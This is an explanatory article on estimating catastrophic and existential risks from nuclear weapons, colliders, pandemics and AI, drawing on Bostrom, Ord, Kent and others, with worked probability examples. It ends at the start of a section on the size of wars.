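# Managing catastrophic and existential tail risks from powerful technologies

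## What is an existential tail risk?

An existential tail risk is a small chance of a disaster that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In statistics, the "tail" is the far end of a distribution, which here means outcomes that are very unlikely and far worse than the typical bad one. Nuclear weapons are the main case because they have the longest record. Writers on the subject apply much of the same reasoning to engineered pathogens, certain physics experiments and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

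### Global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. Any exact threshold is arbitrary, but a commenter on the forum post *New infographic based on The Precipice* sets it at the death of 10% of the human population. War has already caused at least one catastrophe of that size, from which humanity recovered. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimate that the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period killed 19% of the people then alive, the largest share for any conflict in the past two thousand years.

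*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), sorts risks by how many people they threaten (one person, a group, or everybody) and by whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is a personal, "endurable" misfortune, while a genocide is a local, "terminal" one. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom counted a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable because humanity could recover, but he insisted that the label did not make it acceptable.

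Bostrom's later definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Under this definition, a world government that blocked all further technological change and could never be removed could count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed very few people. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, brought the subject to a wide public. It defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. Catastrophic and existential risks therefore overlap but are not the same. The Three Kingdoms wars, for example, killed almost one person in five but did not destroy humanity's long-term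 potential.

To justify giving permanence so much weight, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a much bigger one between 99% and 100%, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom openly states the premise this argument needs, which is that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Someone who rejects the premise can still think extinction terrible, but has less reason to think that most of the loss comes from killing the last 1%.

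### Tails and averages

Human height has a thin tail, which means that extreme values become rare so quickly that no individual can matter much to the total. In an idealised population of men with an average height of 175 cm and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 7 cm, about 1 man in 44 is more than 14 cm above the average, about 1 in 32,000 is more than 28 cm above it, and about 1 in a billion is more than 42 cm above it. Adding a man of 2.2 metres to a group of a thousand raises the average by less than half a millimetre.

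In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme events are common enough for a few of them to dominate the total harm. The standard model is the power law, in which the frequency of events falls by a fixed factor each time their size grows tenfold. The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, lists war deaths, earthquakes and wildfires among the many things that follow a power law over some range of sizes. In one simple version, if one war in ten kills more than a million people, then one in a hundred kills more than ten million and one in a thousand more than a hundred million. The largest wars would be far rarer if war deaths followed a normal distribution, as human heights roughly do.

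An average taken from such a record is unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb assembled 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and print six of them as a sample. The smallest, the Sicilian Vespers of 1282–1302, killed about 4,000 people. The largest, the Second World War, killed about 73 million on their middle estimate. The average of the six is about 23 million, but in 1938 the average of the other five would have been 13 million. The six were chosen for illustration, so they prove nothing about wars in general, but they show how much one later war can change an average.

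The sample average is also usually too low, because the largest events are so rare that most records are too short to include enough of them. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true mean toll is at least 1.5 times the mean of their sample. The tail of the raw data looks heavy enough to imply an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore transformed each death toll *Y* by the function φ(*Y*) = *L* − *H* log((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)), where *L* is the smallest toll under study and *H* is the population of the world. The function hardly changes ordinary values but moves the upper limit to infinity, so the standard mathematics of extremes applies. They fitted the tail to the transformed data and converted the result back. The tolls themselves are often little better than guesses (the 13 million deaths usually given for China's An Lushan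 rebellion could be ten times too high), but Cirillo and Taleb report that their tail estimates hold even when a third of the data is removed.

Expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, can be used to compare rare disasters with common ones. Suppose accidents at one factory kill five people every year, while a second factory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a gas release that would kill 10,000 people, and is otherwise perfectly safe. The expected toll is five deaths a year at the first factory and ten at the second (10,000 × 1/1,000). Over ten years, accidents at the first factory will kill fifty people, but there is a 99% chance that the second will have no deaths. An inspector who relied only on accident records would therefore probably judge the second factory safer, even though its expected toll is twice as high.

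Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, apply the same arithmetic to existential risk and conclude that when the stakes are this large, even an extremely small probability can mean an unacceptable expected loss. People disagree about how far to rely on this calculation when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes almost unlimited.

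### Why technological risks stand apart

Writers in this field separate natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, from those that people create, mainly because humanity has a long record of surviving natural dangers but very little experience of living with the ones it creates.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humans have survived to estimate limits on the risk of natural extinction. If the chance of natural extinction is a constant μ per year, the probability of lasting *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If μ had been as high as 1 in 14,000, the odds of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they treat any higher rate as practically excluded. They think the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, or about 1 in 870 per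 century. Counting the survival of the whole genus *Homo*, about two million years, lowers that limit tenfold. These are upper limits, and the actual risk could be far smaller.

No comparable ceiling exists for dangers that our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear weapons. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues, 2014) points out that the first atomic bomb was a thousand times more destructive than other weapons, that hydrogen bombs were a thousand times more destructive again, and that the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 came only six years after Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt. Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic test, when some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but he still counts it as a risk because people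 have to decide on the knowledge they have at the time.

Technology can also remove natural limits. A germ that spreads easily and kills nearly every host runs out of hosts, so natural selection tends to limit the worst diseases. Beckstead and Ord argue that genetic engineering could get around this limit. They cite a 2001 accident in which Australian researchers modified the mousepox virus, which normally does not kill mice, and produced a strain that killed even mice immune to the original.

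The distinction between natural and human-caused risks is not clear-cut. A new disease may come from nature and then spread by aeroplane, so Ord does not count even naturally arising pandemics as natural risks.

### Ord's estimates and their critics

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, both in total and for each source. The best-known figure is the total, 1 in 6. The table shows his main estimates and the direction he thought each had moved by 2024. "Unaligned AI" roughly means AI systems whose goals conflict with human values.

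| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the century (2020) | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | not discussed |
| Other man-made risks (dystopias, nanotechnology and others) | 1 in 50 | not discussed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | not discussed |
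| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | mixed |
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 | not discussed |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 | no new figure |

These estimates are Ord's own judgements, and he asks readers to treat them as orders of magnitude, each of which "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". They account for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks, and would be substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. More than half of the total risk comes from AI, where there is little history to measure. Nuclear war contributes well under 1% of the total, partly because Ord knew of no scientifically established way for a war with present arsenals to cause extinction. The nuclear figure is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and the chance of a nuclear war could be much higher.

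Four years later, in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord declined to give new estimates because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the four risks he reviewed had changed by that much. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026 with no option to renew. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also stopped funding that work.

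Climate risk was down for two reasons. Emissions had stayed well below the worst pathway, partly because of human action. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which lowered the estimated risk without changing the actual danger. On pandemics, he contrasted the development of several Covid vaccines within a year with weak spending on future defence and continuing research that makes pathogens more dangerous. On AI, he welcomed the new attention from governments but deplored the race between the largest technology companies.

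Critics of the table have mostly questioned its precision. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, the data scientist Steven Stern (2023) distinguishes calibration, whether the probabilities are numerically right, from discrimination, whether they rank the risks correctly. A weather forecaster who often gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about one in six of those days, but nobody can check extinction estimates this way. Stern also cites Jean-Marc Salotti's estimate, based on the history of impacts on the Moon, of a 1 in 300 million chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century. Ord's figure is 300 times higher. The comparison doesn't show who is right, but asteroids are among the best-measured risks in the table, so a gap this large makes a margin of 3 look optimistic for the others.

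MichaelA (2020) was more sympathetic but had the same worry. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he praised Ord for publishing numbers at all but doubted that anyone could know even the order of magnitude. He also found the AI entry ambiguous. It might cover only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes, or also systems that obey a malicious owner, and the remedies differ depending on which is meant.

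titotal makes a less obvious objection, which concerns the act of ranking. Suppose threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B one of 1%, and an analyst puts A at 2% and B at 1.1%. A now heads the list, and it heads the list because of the error. In a simulation of a hundred threats, with errors that typically span two orders of magnitude in either direction, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold. That figure should not be taken literally. It comes from a blog post whose author stresses how uncertain the inputs are, and it assumes an analyst who makes no correction for the effect. The qualitative point seems sound, though, and it bears hardest on the speculative entries, where errors are likely to be largest.

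The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects such forecasts as a guide for governments. Imprecision alone does not justify that conclusion, because a government that refuses to use a number still has to decide how much to spend on the danger, and will rely on some rough sense of its size.

### Deterrence

The best-known proposal for containing the danger of nuclear weapons is deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs its benefit to the actor. A state deters a nuclear attack if its enemy expects to lose more from the retaliation than it could gain from the attack.

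This raises three questions: how large the risks are and how anyone could know, whether threats of retaliation or sabotage can contain them, and what the nuclear record shows about the chances of living with such a technology for a long time.

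## How can anyone estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened?

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but human extinction has never happened, so researchers have to estimate its chance indirectly. They extrapolate from smaller disasters, trace the ways a system could fail, argue from physics, or ask informed people what they believe. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 such estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and found that none of the methods behind them did well on every criterion.

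The word "probability" has two meanings in this literature. Frequentists use it to mean how often something happens over many repetitions, so they need a record of cases to estimate it. Bayesians use it to mean how strongly a person believes that something will happen, and the person revises that belief by a fixed rule (Bayes' theorem) as evidence arrives. Most estimates of existential risk are Bayesian, if only because there are no past existential catastrophes to count.

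### The main methods

The simplest method is to project the frequency of past events forward, or to fit a curve to small events and use it to estimate the chance of a huge one. This works tolerably well for asteroids and solar flares. But a short record tends to make the danger look too small, as it does with wars. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth once every 250 years on average, a century of records would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no impact. The risk modeller Gordon Woo recommends counting near misses as well, since asteroids that pass close by are evidence of how often one should hit. Old records can also mislead because the world has changed. Air travel and crowded cities may have made pandemics more dangerous, while better laboratory safety may have made accidents rarer.

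An analyst can sometimes estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by breaking it into steps that have precedents. Several scientists estimated the chance that research on modified influenza would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would then escape and spread. The inputs were a matter of judgement, and Beard and colleagues report that two of these estimates, made with the same simple model of the same risk, differed by a factor of more than ten million.

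Engineers developed a fuller version of the same idea, the fault tree, to study system failures. It starts from the disaster and works backwards through everything that could cause it, joining causes with "and" where all of them must occur and with "or" where any one is enough. Suppose a germ escapes from a laboratory only if a worker becomes infected (a 1 in 100 chance each year) and quarantine then fails (1 in 50). The chance of an escape is 1 in 5,000 a year, provided the two failures are independent. If staff shortages make both more likely, the true figure is higher. A Bayesian network can handle such connections because it records how each part of the system affects the others, but somebody has to supply a probability for each one.

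Researchers can also adapt existing large models of climate, epidemics or asteroid orbits. Beard and colleagues rate this approach highest for rigour, but few small research groups can do it. Most of these models were designed for ordinary conditions, so when one predicts a catastrophe at the edge of its range, it can be hard to tell whether the danger is real or the model is no longer reliable. In particle physics, where there is no comparable record of disasters, scientists have tried to show that known laws or astronomical observations rule out a catastrophe.

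The remaining option is to ask people for their opinions. About 45% of the sources in the review relied at least partly on subjective judgement, including every source on AI. A survey can average out individual mistakes if people judge independently, but experts in a small field read one another's work and talk to one another. More structured methods require people to explain their reasoning. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and answer again. David Manheim got useful answers by questioning infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. After he asked what would make it impossible and what such a disease would have to be like, most gave estimates that roughly agreed. They still refused to let him quote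 them, for fear of damaging their reputations.

The table gives the reviewers' own informal ratings. "Accessibility" means how easily a small research group could use the method.

| Method | What it needs | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency and simple models | A record of similar or smaller events | Low | Low | High |
| Fault tree | A good understanding of how the system fails | Medium | Low | Medium |
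| Bayesian network | The same, plus a probability for each connection | High/medium | High | Low |
| Adapted scientific model | A tested model and specialists to modify it | High | High | Very low |
| One person's judgement | An informed person | Low/medium | Very low | High |
| Opinion survey | Many independent respondents | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured expert elicitation | Experts, a facilitator and time | High/medium | Medium | Low |
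| Prediction market | Traders and a question that will be settled | Medium | Low | Medium |

A prediction market lets people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as the forecast. This method is flawed for human extinction because nobody would be left to collect winnings.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader should not simply adopt the number. The report gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, and the argument might not be. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. The standard rules of probability give

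P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*),

where the upright bar means "given". The report supplies only P(*X* | *A*).

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term of the formula is still about one in a billion, but the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

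The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. It hardly changes an estimated 10% chance of disaster, and an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to worry about.

Doubt about the argument behind a very low estimate should raise the estimate. The argument could be mistaken in either direction, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. With a middling estimate, doubt might just as well lower it. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument that something is almost certain should make it seem less likely.

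Another objection is that the problem can never go away entirely, because no argument is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues agree, but a separate argument for the same conclusion can shrink the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe after a double failure is still 1 in 1,000, the second half of the formula falls back to one in a billion. Keeping that figure is optimistic, because if two good arguments had both failed, the world would be stranger than anyone thought. The flaws also have to be truly independent, and two papers by colleagues who share the same assumptions may count for little more than one.

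Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

### How often are arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues judge whether an argument is sound by dividing it into a theory, a model and a calculation. For example, an astronomer predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth uses a theory of gravity, builds a model from the asteroid's mass, position and speed, and calculates its path. The theory must be adequate for the purpose (*T*), the model must be adequate too (*M*), and the calculation must be correct (*C*), so the chance that the argument is sound is P(*T*) × P(*M* | *T*) × P(*C*).

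An estimate can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, even if the other two are sound. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because of a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

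There are few hard figures on such errors. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one analysis estimated that the figure would be between 100 and 1,000 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though patients' lives depend on getting the dose right. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results, and audits of working spreadsheets found errors in most of them.

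None of these figures measures P(not *A*) directly. Many of the statistical mistakes were rounding or copying errors, which would rarely overturn a conclusion, and physicists assessing a threat to the whole world are presumably more careful than people filling in spreadsheets. On the other hand, a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. The evidence makes 1 in 1,000 a reasonable starting guess for P(not *A*) when an argument is complicated, and makes one in a billion very hard to believe.

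### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air. If this fusion released enough heat to set off the next layer of air, the reaction could spread around the planet.

The best-known analysis of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere is Los Alamos report LA-602, written by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller in 1946, the year after the first atomic test. Konopinski and Teller had studied the question earlier. The report compares the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where the physicists lacked measurements, they chose the most dangerous plausible value, such as assuming that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than they probably do. Inside Science's *The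 Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but only bombs much larger than those then being considered could have reached the most worrying temperatures.

Konopinski and his colleagues mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In the formula's terms, they had shown that P(*X* | *A*) was practically zero but acknowledged that P(not *A*) was larger than that.

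Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had a separate reason for confidence. In an article reprinted after his death, Bethe (2020) explained that a bomb contains far more inert material than explosive material. The inert parts keep the temperature outside the bomb well below the temperature inside, and nuclear reactions depend very strongly on temperature. This argument does not rest on the balance between fusion and radiation in the air, so it could hold even if the calculation of that balance were wrong. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, re-examined the question and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction.

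One famous number from this episode is much less reliable than the physics. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the planet was below three in a million. Buck reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, one-ninth as large.

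In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) doubts that either number came from a meaningful calculation. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Yet Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, and that he regarded a risk of about three in a million as roughly the highest the war effort could justify.

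The figure could make sense as an allowance for error in the calculations. A physicist who put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of ignition if there was one at 3 in 1,000, would arrive at three in a million. There is no evidence that Compton reasoned this way.

### Are particle colliders safe?

Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000, some people feared that it might create a black hole, or disturb empty space enough to make it collapse into a different state, destroying everything as the collapse spread. The fear that got the most attention involved "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark absent from ordinary atoms. A negatively charged strangelet might absorb nearby nuclei, grow, and eventually convert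 the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

The laboratory's reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, replied with both theory and observation in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A strangelet disaster needs four conditions: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps must survive long enough to matter, their most stable form must carry a negative charge, and the collider must be able to make them. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

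The reviewers also pointed out that similar collisions have occurred naturally for billions of years, as cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit one another and the Moon. About 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, compared with about 2 × 10^11 planned at RHIC. If such collisions could make empty space collapse, it would have happened long ago. The reviewers put the chance that RHIC would cause such a collapse below 2 × 10^−36.

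The same argument is weaker for strangelets. A strangelet created when a cosmic ray hits the Moon keeps moving fast and may break up, whereas a head-on collision in a machine could leave one almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered collisions in deep space. Dangerous strangelets made there would eventually enter stars and blow them apart, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. From this they derived an upper bound on the risk of 2 × 10^−8, or one in 50 million, over RHIC's ten-year life.

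Kent objected to calling this safe. He multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The largest bound in the reviewers' revised paper, 1 in 100,000, corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero, but he complained that physicists had presented the limits as enough to establish safety when they were not. In the first version of their paper, for example, Jaffe and his colleagues described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". De Rújula called multiplying the bound by the world's population "absurd", but did not explain how else to compare a small chance of killing everyone with a certainty of killing a few.

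Kent proposed a stricter standard, based on British rules for nuclear waste. Those rules limit certain risks to about one in a million a year where an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. To be consistent, the limit for an accident that would kill everyone would have to be far below 10^−15 a year, even without counting future generations.

Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the reviewers, Jaffe and colleagues, no longer tried to say what risk was acceptable in their revised paper, and that they conceded every bound based on observation would fail if strangelets had sufficiently awkward properties. But they insisted that theory alone ruled out the danger, and added that a gap in the observational argument does not make a strangelet any more likely.

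That reply is a claim about P(*X* | not *A*). Ord and colleagues concentrate on P(not *A*), the chance that the argument is flawed. They count about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and his colleagues. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the paper calculates. RHIC had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument, in its use of the Earth's survival as evidence. They repaired the gap and still put the risk below 10^−12 a year. Good physicists had missed a flaw in the argument, though its conclusion was still true.

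The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the much more powerful machine near Geneva that started in 2008, changed even more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces its history. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC could make one under certain assumptions. In 2003 a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the machine, answered that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. No experiment had confirmed that process, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

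In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a stronger case. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have become trapped in the Earth or the stars, and any danger would already be apparent. If that reasoning also failed, a black hole would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or so fast that similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

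Ord and colleagues praised this design but did not think it settled the matter. They supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume a probability that low.

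This is the weakest step in their argument. They also saw no good reason to assume a higher number, and a speculative disaster does not become 0.15% likely just because someone finds a mistake in the argument against it. A strangelet disaster would still need all four conditions to hold. Ord and colleagues partly recognise this when they explain why their method would not forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which a pencil could end the world, they say, and not dropping it might be just as dangerous. Colliders fall somewhere between pencils and bombs, but deciding exactly where requires a judgement about physics that the formula does not provide.

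### Who is doing the estimating?

Johnson was also concerned about who reviewed the LHC's safety. All five members of the 2007–08 review group belonged to CERN's theory division, and according to CERN, about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. One of its leading theorists later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", meaning that the physics was clear, but the remark did little to make the reviews more credible. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another argue that it is real, with each then criticising the other.

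The 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how much a risk estimate can depend on who makes it. All seven crew members died after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had recommended against launching, but NASA officials objected angrily and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the inquiry, found that NASA's own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

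Unusually, the shuttles flew enough missions to test these estimates. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, close to what the engineers' estimate implied. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The engineers had no large sample of launches to rely on either, but they knew the machine and had less reason to want a particular answer.

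### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If specialists have interests and blind spots, good general forecasters might do better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked more than 2,000 people to predict world events and found that some, whom it called superforecasters, were consistently more accurate than the rest. But their accuracy fell sharply on questions more than a year ahead, which seriously limits their usefulness for a question about 2100.

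In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 superforecasters and 80 experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasons. The organisers offered prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and persuasive explanations. They could not wait until 2100 to score the long-term forecasts, so they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

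The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap, and AI was the largest source of disagreement.

By 2025 enough of the short-term questions had answers for the institute to compare the two groups. They had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. For instance, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. This is modest evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, but it is little help in judging the risk of extinction, because people who were more accurate in the short term did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term danger.

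### Do the numbers mean anything?

Many social scientists distinguish risk from uncertainty. A casino faces risk, because it knows the odds on a roulette wheel. Someone facing an unprecedented disaster faces uncertainty, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. On this view, "a 6% chance of extinction" makes a guess look like a measurement. The essay's argument against using AI risk forecasts to guide governments rests largely on this concern.

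Bayesians reply that the number is a degree of belief, not a measurement. Stating it precisely lets other people ask for the reasons behind it, disagree with a particular step, and see whether the forecaster changes it when evidence arrives. This is harder when the forecaster only calls a danger "remote", which can mean almost anything. Price adds that the line between risk and uncertainty is blurred in practice. The probabilities used in ordinary risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and experts have to derive them from qualitative evidence, as the *Challenger* engineers did.

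The reply justifies using numbers, but it does not make any particular number reliable. In most sciences a poor starting belief does little harm, because the data soon correct it. Data on extinction are so scarce that the starting belief may largely determine the answer. Two careful people can therefore apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still disagree as much as the experts and the superforecasters do.

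Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how likely something is separately from how confident its scientists are in that judgement. A physicist could then report high confidence that a collider disaster is extremely unlikely, while a forecaster could put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% but report very little confidence in that figure.

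## Does our survival so far show that the risk is small?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Those 81 years are evidence about the danger, but so short a record can rule out only very high risks. Humanity has survived for far longer, but it mostly faced other dangers, and some philosophers doubt that we can learn much from our own survival.

### What 81 quiet years can prove

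Suppose the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war is *p* every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of 81 years without nuclear use is then (1 − *p*)^81. The table shows this chance for four values of *p*, along with the chance of at least one use over the next hundred years.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of nuclear use in the next 100 years |
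|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result a chance of less than 5%. By that standard, the record rules out only a constant annual risk above about 3.6%. A risk just below that limit would still make nuclear use almost certain within a century. The record also does little to distinguish between lower risks, since it is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%.

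Getting a probability for the risk itself requires a starting belief, so "95% confidence" does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 3.6%. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for calculating such a probability. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no nuclear use in 81 years, the chance for the coming year is 1/83, or about 1.2%. Over the next hundred years, the rule gives a 55% chance of nuclear use, rather than the 70% that a fixed 1.2% would imply, because each further year without nuclear use would lower the estimate.

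Laplace's rule treats every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. In 1945 that would have meant a 50% chance of nuclear use in the following year, which is hard to defend. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting belief, puts more weight on values near 0 and 100% and gives 0.6%. The starting date also matters, because counting from 1946 leaves out the only year in which anyone used the bomb. Including 1945 raises Laplace's figure to 2.4%. Defensible choices can therefore change the answer fourfold, from 0.6% to 2.4%.

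The assumption of a constant rate is even more doubtful. Since 1945, more states have acquired nuclear weapons, arsenals have grown and shrunk, and relations between the great powers have alternated between crisis and calm. If the risk varied, the 3.6% limit applies roughly to its average over the period, not to any particular year. Suppose the risk was 30% in one year and 0.5% in each of the other 80. The chance of surviving all 81 years would be 47%, so our survival is quite compatible with one year of very high risk. Near misses are better evidence of whether there was such a year. The average for 1945–2026 would also be a poor guide to the risk in 2027 if conditions had changed.

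### The size of wars

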